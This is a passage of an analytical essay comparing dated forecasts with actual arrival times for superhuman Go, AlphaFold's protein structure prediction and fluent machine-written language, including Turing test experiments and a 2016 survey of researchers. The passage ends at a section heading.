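Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, considers 2017 a reasonable date for top human-level play, because AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, that May. Using this stricter definition would add a year to every error, but Hsu's forecast would still be correct.

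Few of these dates are median forecasts. Hut said "may" and Coulom said "maybe", while Hsu gave a date by which he thought the milestone was possible. Treating them all as medians makes the forecast errors look more precise than they are.

Hut's error was ten times Coulom's in years, but both events took about a fifth of the forecast time. In the lognormal model with σ = 1, a wait at least that short happens about once in 20 unbiased forecasts, so Coulom's error would be unusual without a bias, but quite possible.

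### Hearn's calculation

The calculation began with a handicap game, in which the weaker player places extra stones on the board before play starts. Each stone makes up for roughly one amateur rank. On 7 August 2008 the program MoGo, running on a supercomputer with 800 processor cores, beat the 8-dan professional Myungwan Kim with a nine-stone handicap. St. John (2008), in *computer Go*, reported the game the next day and said it wasn't really historic.

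One of MoGo's programmers said that doubling the program's computation let it beat the original version in 63% of games. Hearn reasoned as follows:

1. Winning 63% of games is worth about half a stone.
2. A full stone therefore takes two doublings, or four times the computation.
3. If computers double in power every two years, each stone takes four years.
4. Kim thought a game at eight stones would be hard, which suggested that MoGo was about eight stones weaker than he was. Closing that gap would take 8 × 4 = 32 years, until 2040.

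The message containing this calculation is undated, but Hearn almost certainly wrote it in February 2009. He said that he had done the calculation in August, when MoGo beat Kim, and that he wanted other people's guesses for a talk on Saturday at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which held its 2009 annual meeting in mid-February. The 32 years should therefore run from 2008, when he did the calculation, rather than from the date of the message.

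He recognised two doubtful assumptions. The date of 2040 would be too early if gains measured against a weaker version of the same program did not continue against other opponents, and too late if the method improved. He guessed that better algorithms would bring the date forward by "maybe a decade", which would still have put it around 2030.

The second assumption failed, and signs of this appeared within months. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* records that later in 2008 Crazy Stone, running on an eight-core personal computer, beat a 4-dan professional with an eight-stone handicap. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* treats each professional rank as a third of a stone. By that conversion, Crazy Stone's result was about as good as MoGo's, with a hundredth as many cores. By Hearn's arithmetic, a hundredfold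 difference in computation is worth more than three stones, or 13 years of hardware progress.

Two games are weak evidence, and the extra cores may have helped MoGo less than he assumed. Correcting for that would have made his forecast even later, so it can't explain why AlphaGo came early.

Later games are better evidence. Zen, a Japanese program, had beaten a professional with a six-stone handicap by 2011, and Crazy Stone beat a top professional with a four-stone handicap in 2013. The handicap had fallen from nine stones to four in under five years, or about one stone a year, which was four times as fast as in the calculation.

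Most of the improvement must have come from better software, even if the forecast also underestimated hardware growth. If computers doubled in power every 18 months, the wait would fall from 32 years to 24. A machine a thousand times more powerful than MoGo's would be worth about five stones and save 20 years, but closing the whole eight-stone gap with hardware alone takes 16 doublings, or about 65,000 times as much computation. AlphaGo used 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors against Fan, according to computer-go.info. To provide a 65,000-fold increase, each graphics processor would have had to do the work of roughly 300,000 of MoGo's cores, which no chip of that time could do.

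### Were experts wrong by a decade?

Silver and Hassabis wrote in January 2016 that experts had predicted it would take at least another ten years for a computer to beat an elite professional. They did not name the experts. Coulom is the obvious candidate, since few people knew more about Go programs, but his forecast was "maybe ten years", which is a weaker claim than "at least ten". DeepMind also had an interest in the later date, because it made AlphaGo look more impressive.

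Other specialists had expected superhuman Go sooner. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, said it would take at most five years. Game AI researchers at a gathering at about the same time generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. Both accounts appeared only after AlphaGo's win, so selective memory could have shaped them, as well as the story that experts were off by a decade.

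Nobody seems to have polled a defined group of experts in the years just before AlphaGo. The closest thing to a systematic poll was in 1997, when Darren Cook, a software developer, asked Go programmers and other enthusiasts when a program would reach 1-dan, a strong amateur rank, and when one would beat the world champion. Hearn asked a mailing list for guesses in 2009, but called this "not a very scientific poll".

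John Tromp, a researcher and amateur player of about 1-dan strength, thought the dates given in Cook's survey were too early. According to computer-go.info, he offered to bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011, and Cook accepted. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) reports that Tromp beat the program Many Faces of Go 4–0 in 2010 but lost 3–1 to Zen in January 2012. If Cook thought the bet was fair, this milestone arrived about a year late, unlike AlphaGo's win, which came earlier than forecast. Tromp's defeat might have come in time if Zen had played in 2010, but Zen's author had said it would not take part.

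Ordinary players were also unsure. *When do you think computers 9 dan?* (phillip1882, 2015), a poll on a Go forum, received 21 votes between June and October. Three members chose 2020, eight chose 2025, six chose 2030 and four chose 2035 or later. The median was 2025, nine years after the win over Lee. The sample is tiny and self-selected, and one member asked what "9 dan" meant, so the poll only illustrates what some players thought.

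In June 2015, one member of the forum came close to describing AlphaGo. He wrote that more computing power would probably not help much, but that a neural network might propose a few moves and tree search might choose between them. He thought it was too early to say how well this would work and called the date unpredictable. A year earlier, a reader of a blog post about *The Mystery of Go* had asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). The reader expected such a program to be interesting but not among the best. Both people identified parts of the next method, but neither could tell that it would work within two years.

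### Was AlphaGo ahead of the trend?

The date at which the trend reaches top professional level depends on which years are used to measure it. According to *Computers are very good at the game of Go*, the program Zen rose from 1-dan to 5-dan on KGS, a popular Go server, between 2009 and 2012. The website computer-go.info equates the top professional rank with amateur 9-dan. At that rate, Zen would have gained the remaining four ranks by 2015.

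But progress then slowed. In mid-2015 one forum member put the strongest programs at around 6-dan, and others thought that was too generous. At that slower rate of one rank every three years, programs would not reach 9-dan until 2024. AlphaGo was slightly behind the faster trend, which gives Yamashita's date, but eight years ahead of the slower one, which gives Coulom's. Server ranks are a rough measure because they vary with the server and the speed of play, but more precise ratings would not show which period's trend to extend.

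Yudkowsky takes AlphaGo as evidence that AI abilities can jump. In a passage quoted in *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, he argues that AlphaGo contained little innovation but still broke the trend in Go performance. The technology had many gradual precursors, but he says they would not form a smooth line on a graph of playing ability. The results partly support him. A single-machine version of AlphaGo won 499 of 500 games against other leading programs, and AlphaGo could also beat them after giving them four free moves.

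But those programs had also begun to improve quickly. Go programmers started to use deep neural networks in late 2014. A program by one or two researchers at Facebook gained two or three ranks within months to reach 5-dan, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7-dan in January 2016. Match results collected by computer-go.info show that on 23 March, just after AlphaGo's match with Lee, Zen beat the 9-dan professional Koichi Kobayashi with a three-stone handicap. Facebook's program lost to him with the same handicap.

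On this evidence, the best rival program was about three stones weaker than a top professional. At the 2008–2013 rate of improvement, about one stone a year, it would have caught up in about 2019. AlphaGo was therefore perhaps three years ahead of the rest of the field, although this estimate relies on a single game and on a rate that had not held since 2013. 2019 would still have been five years earlier than Coulom forecast.

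Some of the lead came from hardware. In November 2014, programs competed in one event on dual-core laptops, while the largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. DeepMind tested versions with different amounts of hardware, and their Elo ratings ranged from around 2,200 to well over 3,000. A player rated 800 points above an opponent should score about 99%, and this range covers the difference between a good amateur and a professional. Constantin (2017), in *Performance Trends in AI*, points out that exponential growth in hardware produced only roughly linear gains in these ratings, so each further gain required much more additional hardware than the last.

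Hardware can't account for the whole lead, because AlphaGo's policy network could beat leading programs without any search. To divide the lead fairly between hardware and software, someone would have to run Crazy Stone or Zen on AlphaGo's computers. Staff also mattered, since DeepMind had 15 to 20 people working on AlphaGo, including experts in computer Go, whereas most earlier programs came from individuals or very small teams. A trend based on those programs reflected how fast small teams were improving, so it could not be used to predict when a large company would start working on Go.

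### The right date with the wrong method

Hsu expected brute force to win, as it had in chess. He planned to discard unpromising lines of play early and to reuse the results of local battles. He also counted on three speedups of a hundredfold each, from better chips, from running 480 of them together, and from ten more years of progress in chip-making. Together these would make a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue, able to search more than 100 trillion positions a second.

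Hsu's machine would have searched about a billion times more positions than AlphaGo did, based on Silver and Hassabis's statement that Deep Blue searched thousands of times more than AlphaGo. Hsu also thought that Monte Carlo methods would not play a significant role in beating the best players, but AlphaGo relied on them.

Hsu's forecast may have been lucky, but part of his argument did not depend on brute force. He compared Go programmers who dismissed large searches to the chess programmers of 40 years earlier, who had made little progress until they adopted a method that improved with faster computers. Go programs had a similar problem in the early 2000s, when extra processing power helped them little. Monte Carlo tree search removed that obstacle from 2006, and both it and AlphaGo's networks could use much more computation. Hsu chose the wrong method, but he was right that Go programs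 would succeed with one that improved with faster computers.

Hsu was also planning to build such a machine. His forecast that some team could do it within ten years was met 19 months early, but by another company, using a different method from the brute-force approach he had planned. The view that separates schedules from capabilities would predict this outcome, but this is only one example, and Hsu had not promised a finishing date for his own project.

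### What Go alone can show

The forecasts in the table all concern the same event, and nearly all the errors would have moved in the same direction if DeepMind had started five years later. Go therefore counts as only one case. Coulom, who built one of the best Go programs in the world, gave a date eight years too late, which counts against the idea that people who build AI systems always give dates that are too early.

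The bet between Cook and Tromp makes it harder to say that people simply underestimated Go programs. Programs reached amateur level later than forecast, then reached the top level earlier than forecast only four years afterward. In between, programmers found a better method and a large company paid for a serious attempt. DeepMind's announcement does not give the team's own schedule for AlphaGo, so the case can't be used to test the planning fallacy.

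## Protein structure prediction: a surprise with few dated forecasts

Almost nobody wrote down when they expected protein structure prediction to be solved, whereas several people had published dates for computer Go before AlphaGo won. Progress in protein structure prediction is still much better documented than progress in Go, because researchers have tested their methods in a blind contest every two years since 1994.

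### The problem and the contest

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Finding the shape in a laboratory can take years, but reading the order of the amino acids is quick. The chemist Christian Anfinsen argued in 1972 that the order should fully determine the shape, so in theory a computer could work out the shape from the order. *AlphaFold* (2020), DeepMind's announcement of its results, cites an estimate of 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes for a typical protein, which is too many for a computer to try them all.

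Researchers had thought they were close before. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) describes excitement in the early 1990s about rapid progress. The new methods did poorly in practice, and some of their successes may have been with proteins whose structures the researchers already knew.

John Moult of the University of Maryland and others started a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) to prevent this. The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have just worked out but not published, or are about to work out. Teams receive only the amino acid sequences and usually have three weeks to submit their predictions. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratory structures, without knowing which team made which prediction.

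The main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one and calculate the percentages of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of an atom.) GDT is the average of these four percentages.

A random guess scores around 20, and a prediction with the right overall shape scores around 50. Above 80, the details are increasingly correct. According to Moult, researchers informally regard a prediction that scores about 90 as comparable to laboratory results. Nobody expects a perfect 100, since the laboratory structures also contain errors.

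### Ten flat years, then three large gains

The hardest proteins in the contest have no detectable relative with a known structure that a program could use as a template. The best scores on these proteins barely changed for about ten years before 2012.

The next advance came from comparing related proteins. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often occurs alongside a compensating mutation in the other. A program can therefore compare many related sequences and infer which parts of the chain are close together. Better statistical methods from about 2010, and then neural networks, made these inferences much more accurate.

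By 2016 the best team averaged about 40 on the hardest proteins, according to *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13*, a blog post by automatic-ally (2018). DeepMind first entered in 2018 and won with the original AlphaFold, which had a median score of about 59 on these proteins. In November 2020 AlphaFold 2 scored a median of 87 on them and 92.4 on all the proteins. CASP announced that the program had matched laboratory accuracy for about two-thirds of the proteins. The 2020 proteins were harder than those in the previous few contests, so an easy year can't explain the scores. Nature's *After AlphaFold* quotes Moult as saying that "in some sense, the problem is solved", though this applied only to single protein chains.

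### Forecasts written before the result

The clearest dated forecast came from Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who had entered his own prediction model in the 2018 contest. After the conference, he wrote in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) that if the trend, including AlphaFold's result, continued, the problem might count as solved "in two CASPs, i.e. four years". By "solved" he meant an average score of about 85 on the hardest proteins, which he considered enough to get the overall shape right.

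AlphaFold 2 reached about that level in two years. If 2022 was AlQuraishi's median date, the error was −2 years and the wait was half as long as forecast. In the lognormal model with σ = 1, about a quarter of unbiased forecasts have waits at least that short, so this would be only a mild surprise. But his forecast was conditional on the trend continuing, and he saw "no real reason" to believe it would without new ideas. He pointed out that the supply of new protein structures, which programs learn from, was not growing any faster. His real median was therefore probably later than 2022.

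Two other writers gave similar dates. In December 2018 automatic-ally, responding to AlQuraishi's post, calculated that about two more gains of the same size would bring the score to 100, which also implies 2022. KDnuggets' *A Summary of DeepMind’s Protein Folding Upset at CASP13* (2019) estimated that reaching 85 at AlphaFold's pace would take about four years, the same score and period that AlQuraishi had used. Both are better counted as repetitions of his forecast than as independent ones.

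Other researchers wrote about the future without giving dates. In *13th Community Wide Experiment*, the call for entries to the 2018 contest, CASP's organisers hoped for "even more spectacular progress" and promised surprises. *AlphaFold*, a post from the protein-folding game Foldit about the 2018 result, described the problem as "still far from" solved.

The organisers also assumed that programs would need to simulate the physics of atoms to get every detail right, so in 2008 they added a category for refining rough predictions. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, concluded from AlphaFold 2's results that this assumption was probably wrong. A forecaster who shared it might well have expected high accuracy to take much longer, but the organisers attached no date to it.

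Metaculus asked whether there would be a breakthrough in protein structure prediction before 2031. Its users now put the chance at 99%, but that estimate takes AlphaFold 2 into account. Even their earlier probabilities would be weak evidence of when they expected the breakthrough. Someone who expected it in 2021 and someone who expected it in 2029 could both have answered 80% and received an excellent Brier score of 0.04.

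### Extending the trend

Nobody seems to have published a forecast extending the trend in CASP scores before the 2018 contest, but the scores can show what such a forecast would have been. AlQuraishi estimated that AlphaFold's gain in 2018 was about 1.8 times the average gain per contest between 2012 and 2016. AlphaFold gained about 18 points, so the earlier average was about 10. He also thought the gain from 2014 to 2016 was about as large as AlphaFold's.

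AlphaFold 2 scored 87 on the hardest proteins in 2020. The table shows the first contest in which the best team would reach that score if these gains continued in a straight line from 40 in 2016 or 59 in 2018. The figures are rough because they mix averages with medians and the difficulty of the proteins varies between contests.

| Results available | Period used for the trend | Gain per contest | First contest at 87 |
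|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2016 | 2002–2016 | 3 points | About 2050 |
| Up to 2016 | 2012–2016 | 10 points | 2026 |
| Up to 2016 | 2014–2016 | 18 points | 2022 |
| Up to 2018 | 2012–2018 | 13 points | 2024 |
| Up to 2018 | 2016–2018 | 19 points | 2022 |

As with Go, the forecast date depends heavily on which years the forecaster uses. In 2016, a forecaster could have cautiously predicted 2050 based on the long standstill, or more boldly predicted 2022 based on the latest contest. The 2018 result made the most pessimistic forecast hard to defend but did not make the boldest date earlier.

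None of these lines reaches 87 by 2020. Reaching that score required a gain of 28 points in a single contest, about one and a half times the largest previous gain. AlphaFold 2 was therefore ahead of every trend, though only by one or two contests if the trend includes the 2018 result.

### What people remembered afterwards

The best-known claim about how early AlphaFold 2 arrived comes from Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate and then president of the Royal Society, who says in DeepMind's announcement that the advance came "decades before many people in the field would have predicted". He is describing what people would have said if asked, and he names no one who had made such a prediction. A scientist supplying a quotation for a company's announcement also has little reason to play down the result. In the same announcement, Moult recalls having wondered whether the field would ever get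 there, but he doesn't give a date by which he had expected it to.

Similar statements appeared elsewhere within weeks. ASBMB's *AI makes huge progress predicting how proteins fold* described a problem that had seemed likely to frustrate chemists for "many decades to come". Counting these statements as separate failed forecasts would be a mistake, because they all came from people who had just learned the answer.

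AlQuraishi (2020) recalled a more precise expectation in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*. He wrote that in 2018 he had expected most proteins to score above 90 only in the late 2020s, but acknowledged that he had not included this in his earlier post. If we take the date as 2028, AlphaFold 2 took a fifth of the expected time, the same ratio as for Coulom's forecast about Go. An unbiased forecast would be that far off about one time in 20, compared with one in four for the date he had published. The case therefore looks striking only if one relies on his memory instead of his published forecast.

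There is some reason to trust his memory. When people on Twitter quoted his 2018 post as a correct prediction, he turned down the credit, replying that he "most certainly had not" predicted the result. But he was writing just after a scientific advance that he said was faster than any he had ever expected to see, and the shock may have made his earlier expectations seem further off than they were.

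People's actions before the announcement are better evidence of their surprise. The Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14* was written by someone who had chosen structure prediction for a doctorate, expecting the problem to take several more years, and who now wondered about changing topic. When AlQuraishi heard that DeepMind was about to declare the problem solved, he guessed a median score of about 80, and the actual figure shocked him again a few days later.

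The assessors were also suspicious. Lupas and colleagues recall a meeting in August 2020, when the winning team was still known only as group 427. One assessor, Nick Grishin, said that either the group was close to solving the problem "or they cheated somehow". The assessors gave the teams a protein whose structure Lupas's laboratory had tried and failed for almost ten years to work out from its own X-ray data, so nobody could have copied the answer. Group 427's prediction was good enough for the laboratory to solve the structure.

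People who suspect cheating clearly weren't expecting such a good result. But they could have expected it in 2025 or in 2050, so their surprise can't be used to measure a forecast error in years.

### Whether the 2018 result served as a warning

Researchers learned a lot from the first AlphaFold, but they used what they learned more to improve their programs than to revise their forecast dates. By 2020 other groups' automatic servers were about as accurate as the best entries of 2018. The Oxford student noted that two leading academic laboratories had adopted many of AlphaFold's ideas.

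By then DeepMind had largely replaced those ideas. The first AlphaFold, in 2018, used a neural network to predict the distances between amino acids, and a separate step then found a shape that fitted them. AlphaFold 2 used a single network, which DeepMind trained end to end to predict the finished structure from the sequences. A forecast of how far the 2018 method could go would therefore have missed this change of method.

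AlQuraishi did treat the 2018 result as a warning and included it in his four-year estimate. But he also worried that people had left the conference "a bit too optimistic". He had a good argument, because the gain came from combining two existing advances and from the arrival of a large, well-funded company, and each of those could happen only once. One academic group had found a better way to describe distances, and another had a better way to fold the chain. AlphaFold used both, and he thought the field might have combined them by 2020 without DeepMind.

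AlQuraishi's expectations turned out to be reasonable for every team except DeepMind. In 2020 he observed that the second-best team had achieved about the accuracy he had expected by 2022. One explanation for why capabilities arrive early is that only the fastest team has to succeed, and forecasters overlook some of the teams. That explanation only partly fits here, because AlQuraishi was well aware of DeepMind but underestimated how much further it would get.

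He also built prediction programs himself, as Coulom did for Go, and both men gave dates that were too late. This is hard to reconcile with a lateness bias among people working on the problem. But two forecasters are a very small sample, and their cases are not independent because the same company surprised them both.

### The forecast for the next contest

After AlphaFold 2, forecasters expected Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company, to win the protein structure prediction contest again in 2022. In December 2021, Metaculus opened the question *Will an Alphabet company win the general category for protein structure prediction* (2021), and the 127 people who answered it gave Alphabet a 90% chance. The question resolved as "no", for a Brier score of 0.81.

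DeepMind had not entered. A Metaculus essayist had identified this risk before the contest. The essayist expected Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company, to win if it took part, but gave only even odds that it would, because it had already gained the publicity and might prefer to work on drug discovery. The essayist put the overall chance of a win at 40%, which implies about 80% if Alphabet entered. A forecast of 90% overall required being at least 90% sure that Alphabet would enter.

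DeepMind had also released AlphaFold 2's code in 2021, so its rivals could use it. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (2025) reports that the winning approaches in 2022 all built on AlphaFold 2. Entrants also used a DeepMind method to predict how several proteins fit together. Proteopedia's *Theoretical models* gives a success rate of 90% on that task, up from 31% in 2020.

A single failed 90% forecast is weak evidence of overconfidence, since one in ten such forecasts should fail. This failure also isn't evidence that AI arrives later than forecast, because the forecasters were right about how good the technology was, but the question depended on whether a company would choose to compete.

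## Fluent machine-written language: forecasts before GPT-2, GPT-3 and ChatGPT

Dated forecasts about machine-written language go back to one that Alan Turing published in 1950, earlier than those for Go or protein structure. The forecasters had different tasks in mind, such as fooling a judge in conversation or writing a good school essay, and machines managed these tasks in different years. Whether fluent language came early or late therefore depends on the task as well as the forecast.

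### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

A language model learns the statistical patterns of text to predict the next word (Dolan, 2026, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*). It writes by picking a likely next word, adding it to the text and repeating. It learns grammar and facts without anyone programming them in, as training adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside its neural network, to improve its predictions.

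In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It could keep up a plausible style for several paragraphs, though OpenAI warned that it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. GPT-3, released in 2020, worked in much the same way but had 175 billion parameters. It could often do a new task if the user included a few examples in the prompt. In OpenAI's own tests, readers correctly judged whether short news articles were written by GPT-3 or by a human 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

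ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was free and easy to use. It ran on a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on people's ratings of its answers, so that it would reply to a question instead of just continuing the text. Fluent short prose had already arrived by 2020, more than two years before most of the public noticed.

### Turing's two forecasts

In Turing's imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Turing (1950) believed that by about 2000 an average interrogator would "not have more than 70 per cent chance" of being right after five minutes, meaning that machines would fool at least 30% of judges.

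Turing also said the machine would need about a billion binary digits of memory, or 125 megabytes. The computer then working at Manchester had 165,000, so he was counting on roughly a 6,000-fold increase. An ordinary home computer did have about that much memory by 2000, but nobody knew how to write the program. The method that eventually worked also needed far more memory. GPT-3's parameters, stored at 16 binary digits each, take up 2,800 times Turing's figure.

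No program had convincingly succeeded by 2000. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest held from 1991 to 2019, offered $25,000 for a chatbot that could fool half the judges, but nobody won that money. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled 10 of 30 judges in five-minute conversations in London. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) points out that the chatbot's persona, a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, may have made the judges more forgiving.

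They also object that the organisers mistook Turing's prediction for his pass mark. *Who are you?* (2026) also distinguishes the two. Turing's standard for passing was whether interrogators go wrong as often as they do when a man pretends to be a woman. This is a good reason to deny that the chatbot passed the test, but 30% is still the right figure for grading the forecast. By that measure, Turing's forecast came true 14 years late, although with only 30 judges the chatbot's true success rate could easily have been 20%.

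March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, is a safer date for the fulfillment of Turing's forecast, which makes the forecast 23 years too early. *Who are you?* reports that people who chatted with GPT-4 took it for a human in 49.7% of games when it had the best prompt, compared with 66% for real people.

Turing gave a much later date for a harder test. In *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952), a BBC radio discussion, the mathematician Max Newman asked about a contest with no questions barred, and Turing replied that it would take "at least 100 years". The two forecasts are compatible, because fooling 30% of judges for five minutes is much easier than holding out against any question. But citing only the first makes Turing look too optimistic about machines, while citing only the second may soon make him look too pessimistic.

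### Turing tests since 2025

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), first released in 2025, describes an experiment with 126 students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a paid online study site. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. Some models received a persona prompt telling them to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Others received little more than some background information and the instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. The researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-following chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the interrogators were paying attention. They later ran a second experiment with 205 new participants and 15-minute conversations.

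Temtsin and colleagues brought people to a university in New Zealand and set no time limit. They tested GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, in 37 games. In another 37 games, a man pretended to be a woman, as in Turing's original example.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran 36 games in Finnish in May 2026, also without a time limit. Judges asked at least three questions and saw the answers from a person and from ChatGPT 5.2 together.

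| Experiment | Model | Time limit | Games | Judges who took the model for the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 254 | 73% |
| Jones and Bergen | LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 5 minutes | 247 | 56% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 minutes | 141 | 36% |
| Jones and Bergen | ELIZA | 5 minutes | 133 | 23% |
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 150 | 59% |
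| Jones and Bergen | ELIZA | 15 minutes | 95 | 17% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | None | 37 | 3% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 | None | 36 | 44%, with 8% undecided |

GPT-4.5 reached Turing's 30% even without the persona. With it, judges picked the model as the human almost three times out of four. Turing's 30% seems easy to reach, since ELIZA fooled 27% of the Prolific judges. But some judges picked ELIZA because they thought an AI would not be so rude or sarcastic, and hardly anyone in the 1960s would have reasoned that way.

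The New Zealand result seems to contradict the other experiments. Only one of the 37 interrogators who had to tell a machine from a human was wrong, compared with 21 of the 37 who had to tell a man from a woman. Temtsin and colleagues suspect that short time limits helped the models in other experiments, but time is probably not the main reason, because game length made no significant difference to accuracy in their own data and GPT-5 still did well in 15-minute games. The model and the prompt seem likelier explanations. Their prompt asked for formal language, and in San Diego's experiments GPT-4o, which is of the same generation as their model, fooled only 21% of judges when it was not given a persona.

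Before the Finnish experiment, Segersven and Henttonen registered a prediction that judges would do better than chance, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs so much from the written language. Of the judges who reached a decision, 17 were right and 16 were wrong. With so few games, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34% to 69%, so this is weak evidence that the model was indistinguishable from a person. Still, the researchers had underestimated the model, and so had the judges, who cited colloquial language as a sign of a human in 23 assessments and were correct in only two of them.

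This experiment also bears on how much the prompt helps a model appear human. Bergen told Dolan that models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that would take. The researchers in Finland asked the model to write its own role prompt, then added an instruction to match the length of the human's answer.

### Kapor and Kurzweil's bet

In 2002 Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil $20,000 that no machine would pass a Turing test by 2029, with the money to go to a charity of the winner's choice. The test they agreed on is far stricter than a five-minute chat. Each of three judges interviews the machine and three people for two hours apiece. The machine must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must also rank it at least as human as two of the three people.

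If both men thought the bet was fair, Kurzweil's median date was 2029 or earlier and Kapor's was later. None of the experiments above settles the bet. Even the Finnish games, which lasted 30 to 100 minutes, involved a median of only five questions.

Kapor argued that human intelligence depends on having a body, so judges would be able to identify a machine without one. The evidence is mixed. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which a model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear. But in the Finnish games, judges who looked for signs of physical experience did no better than chance, and Jones and Bergen found that asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies. The models have trained on a great deal of human writing about experiences such as being in love or feeling the wind.

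Kurzweil expected faster computers and a detailed understanding of the brain to produce the winning machine. Language models needed the faster computers, but their developers did not have to reverse-engineer a brain. If he wins, he will resemble Hsu, who gave a good date for Go but expected the wrong method.

### Winograd schemas

In 2012 Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who thought the Turing test rewarded tricks, proposed a test meant to be harder to fake. It used Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" means the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. People find this easy because they know how trophies and suitcases work. The designers tried to choose sentences that a program could not resolve by looking up which words tend to occur together.

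The test proposed in "The Winograd Schema Challenge" was expected to require common sense, but the paper did not forecast when a program would do well on it. In the first contest, in 2016, the best program scored 58%, and the prize required 90%. GPT-2 scored about 71% on the standard collection of questions in 2019, and another language model, with extra training on similar sentences, reached 90% by the end of that year.

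Researchers then argued over whether the test had measured common sense at all. On a larger collection designed to remove accidental clues, the same kind of model scored 79%, against 94% for people. The expectation, which concerned method and gave no date, was wrong, or at least the test was flawed. CASP's organisers had made a similar mistake in expecting that accurate protein prediction would require simulating atoms.

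### The language items in the 2016 survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) has the best set of dated forecasts, from a survey of machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016. Between 27 and 42 of them answered each question in the table. The median dates are counted from the middle of the survey period, and the arrival dates are the earliest that seem defensible.

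| Milestone, with the survey's key wording | Median wait | Median date | Arrival | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A high-school history essay that "would receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors" | 9.6 years | Early 2026 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | −3 years |
| "concise, efficient, human-readable Python code to implement simple algorithms like quicksort" | 8.2 years | Mid-2024 | OpenAI's Codex, mid-2021 | −3 years |
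| Translation as good as that of someone "fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation" | 8 years | Mid-2024 | Disputed, perhaps GPT-4 in 2023 | About −1 year |
| A song "experienced listeners can't distinguish from a new song by Taylor Swift" | 10.8 years | Early 2027 | No clear date | Not yet known |
| A song "good enough to reach the US Top 40" | 11.4 years | Late 2027 | No clear date | Not yet known |
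| Fiction "good enough to make it to the New York Times best-seller list" | 33 years | 2049 | No clear date | Not yet known |

The essay and coding milestones are the clearest cases of early arrival, though the wording of the questions leaves some room for argument. In 2016, plagiarism detectors checked for copied passages, and ChatGPT's essays would usually have got past them. Teachers now also use detectors that check for machine-written text. The coding question asked for a program that could write a sorting algorithm from a description of a sorted list and a few examples, but quicksort appears many times in the public code used to train models.

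Translation is harder to date because the question covered most types of text and most popular languages, including difficult ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic. Microsoft announced in 2018 that it had matched human translators on Chinese news, but that covered only one language pair and one type of text. Asterisk graded the list in 2023 and did not count the milestone as reached. If that verdict was right and the remaining languages took another year or two, translation arrived on time or slightly late.

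The songs and the best-seller can't yet be late, because their median dates are still to come. It's also unclear what "good enough" means. A song's chart position depends on marketing and the singer's fame, so a machine could write a song that was good enough but never charted. In November 2025 an AI-generated country song topped a Billboard chart, but that chart counted only paid downloads of country music, and topping it takes far fewer sales than reaching the Top 40.

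Researchers in the survey also gave medians of 7.2 to 10 years for three kinds of question answering, from easily searched facts to questions with no definite answer. Asterisk dates all three to 2022, which makes them one to four years early. The median was 8.2 years for a telephone banking service that would work as well as human operators, "without annoying customers more than humans". Asterisk did not count this as reached in 2023, and it may well have missed its forecast date of mid-2024. A banking service has to work on nearly every call, whereas producing a good essay takes only one success.

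Asterisk's forecast dates differ from those in the table. It gives forecasts of 2023 for the essay and 2026 for the Python code, and dates the milestones themselves to 2023 and 2021. The difference probably comes from how each source combined the survey answers. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the year when an event would have a given probability and others for the probability by a given year, then averaged curves fitted to both. Asterisk used the researchers' median predictions of the year. By the same survey, the essay was therefore either three years early or on time, depending on the method.

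### Late for Turing, early for the researchers

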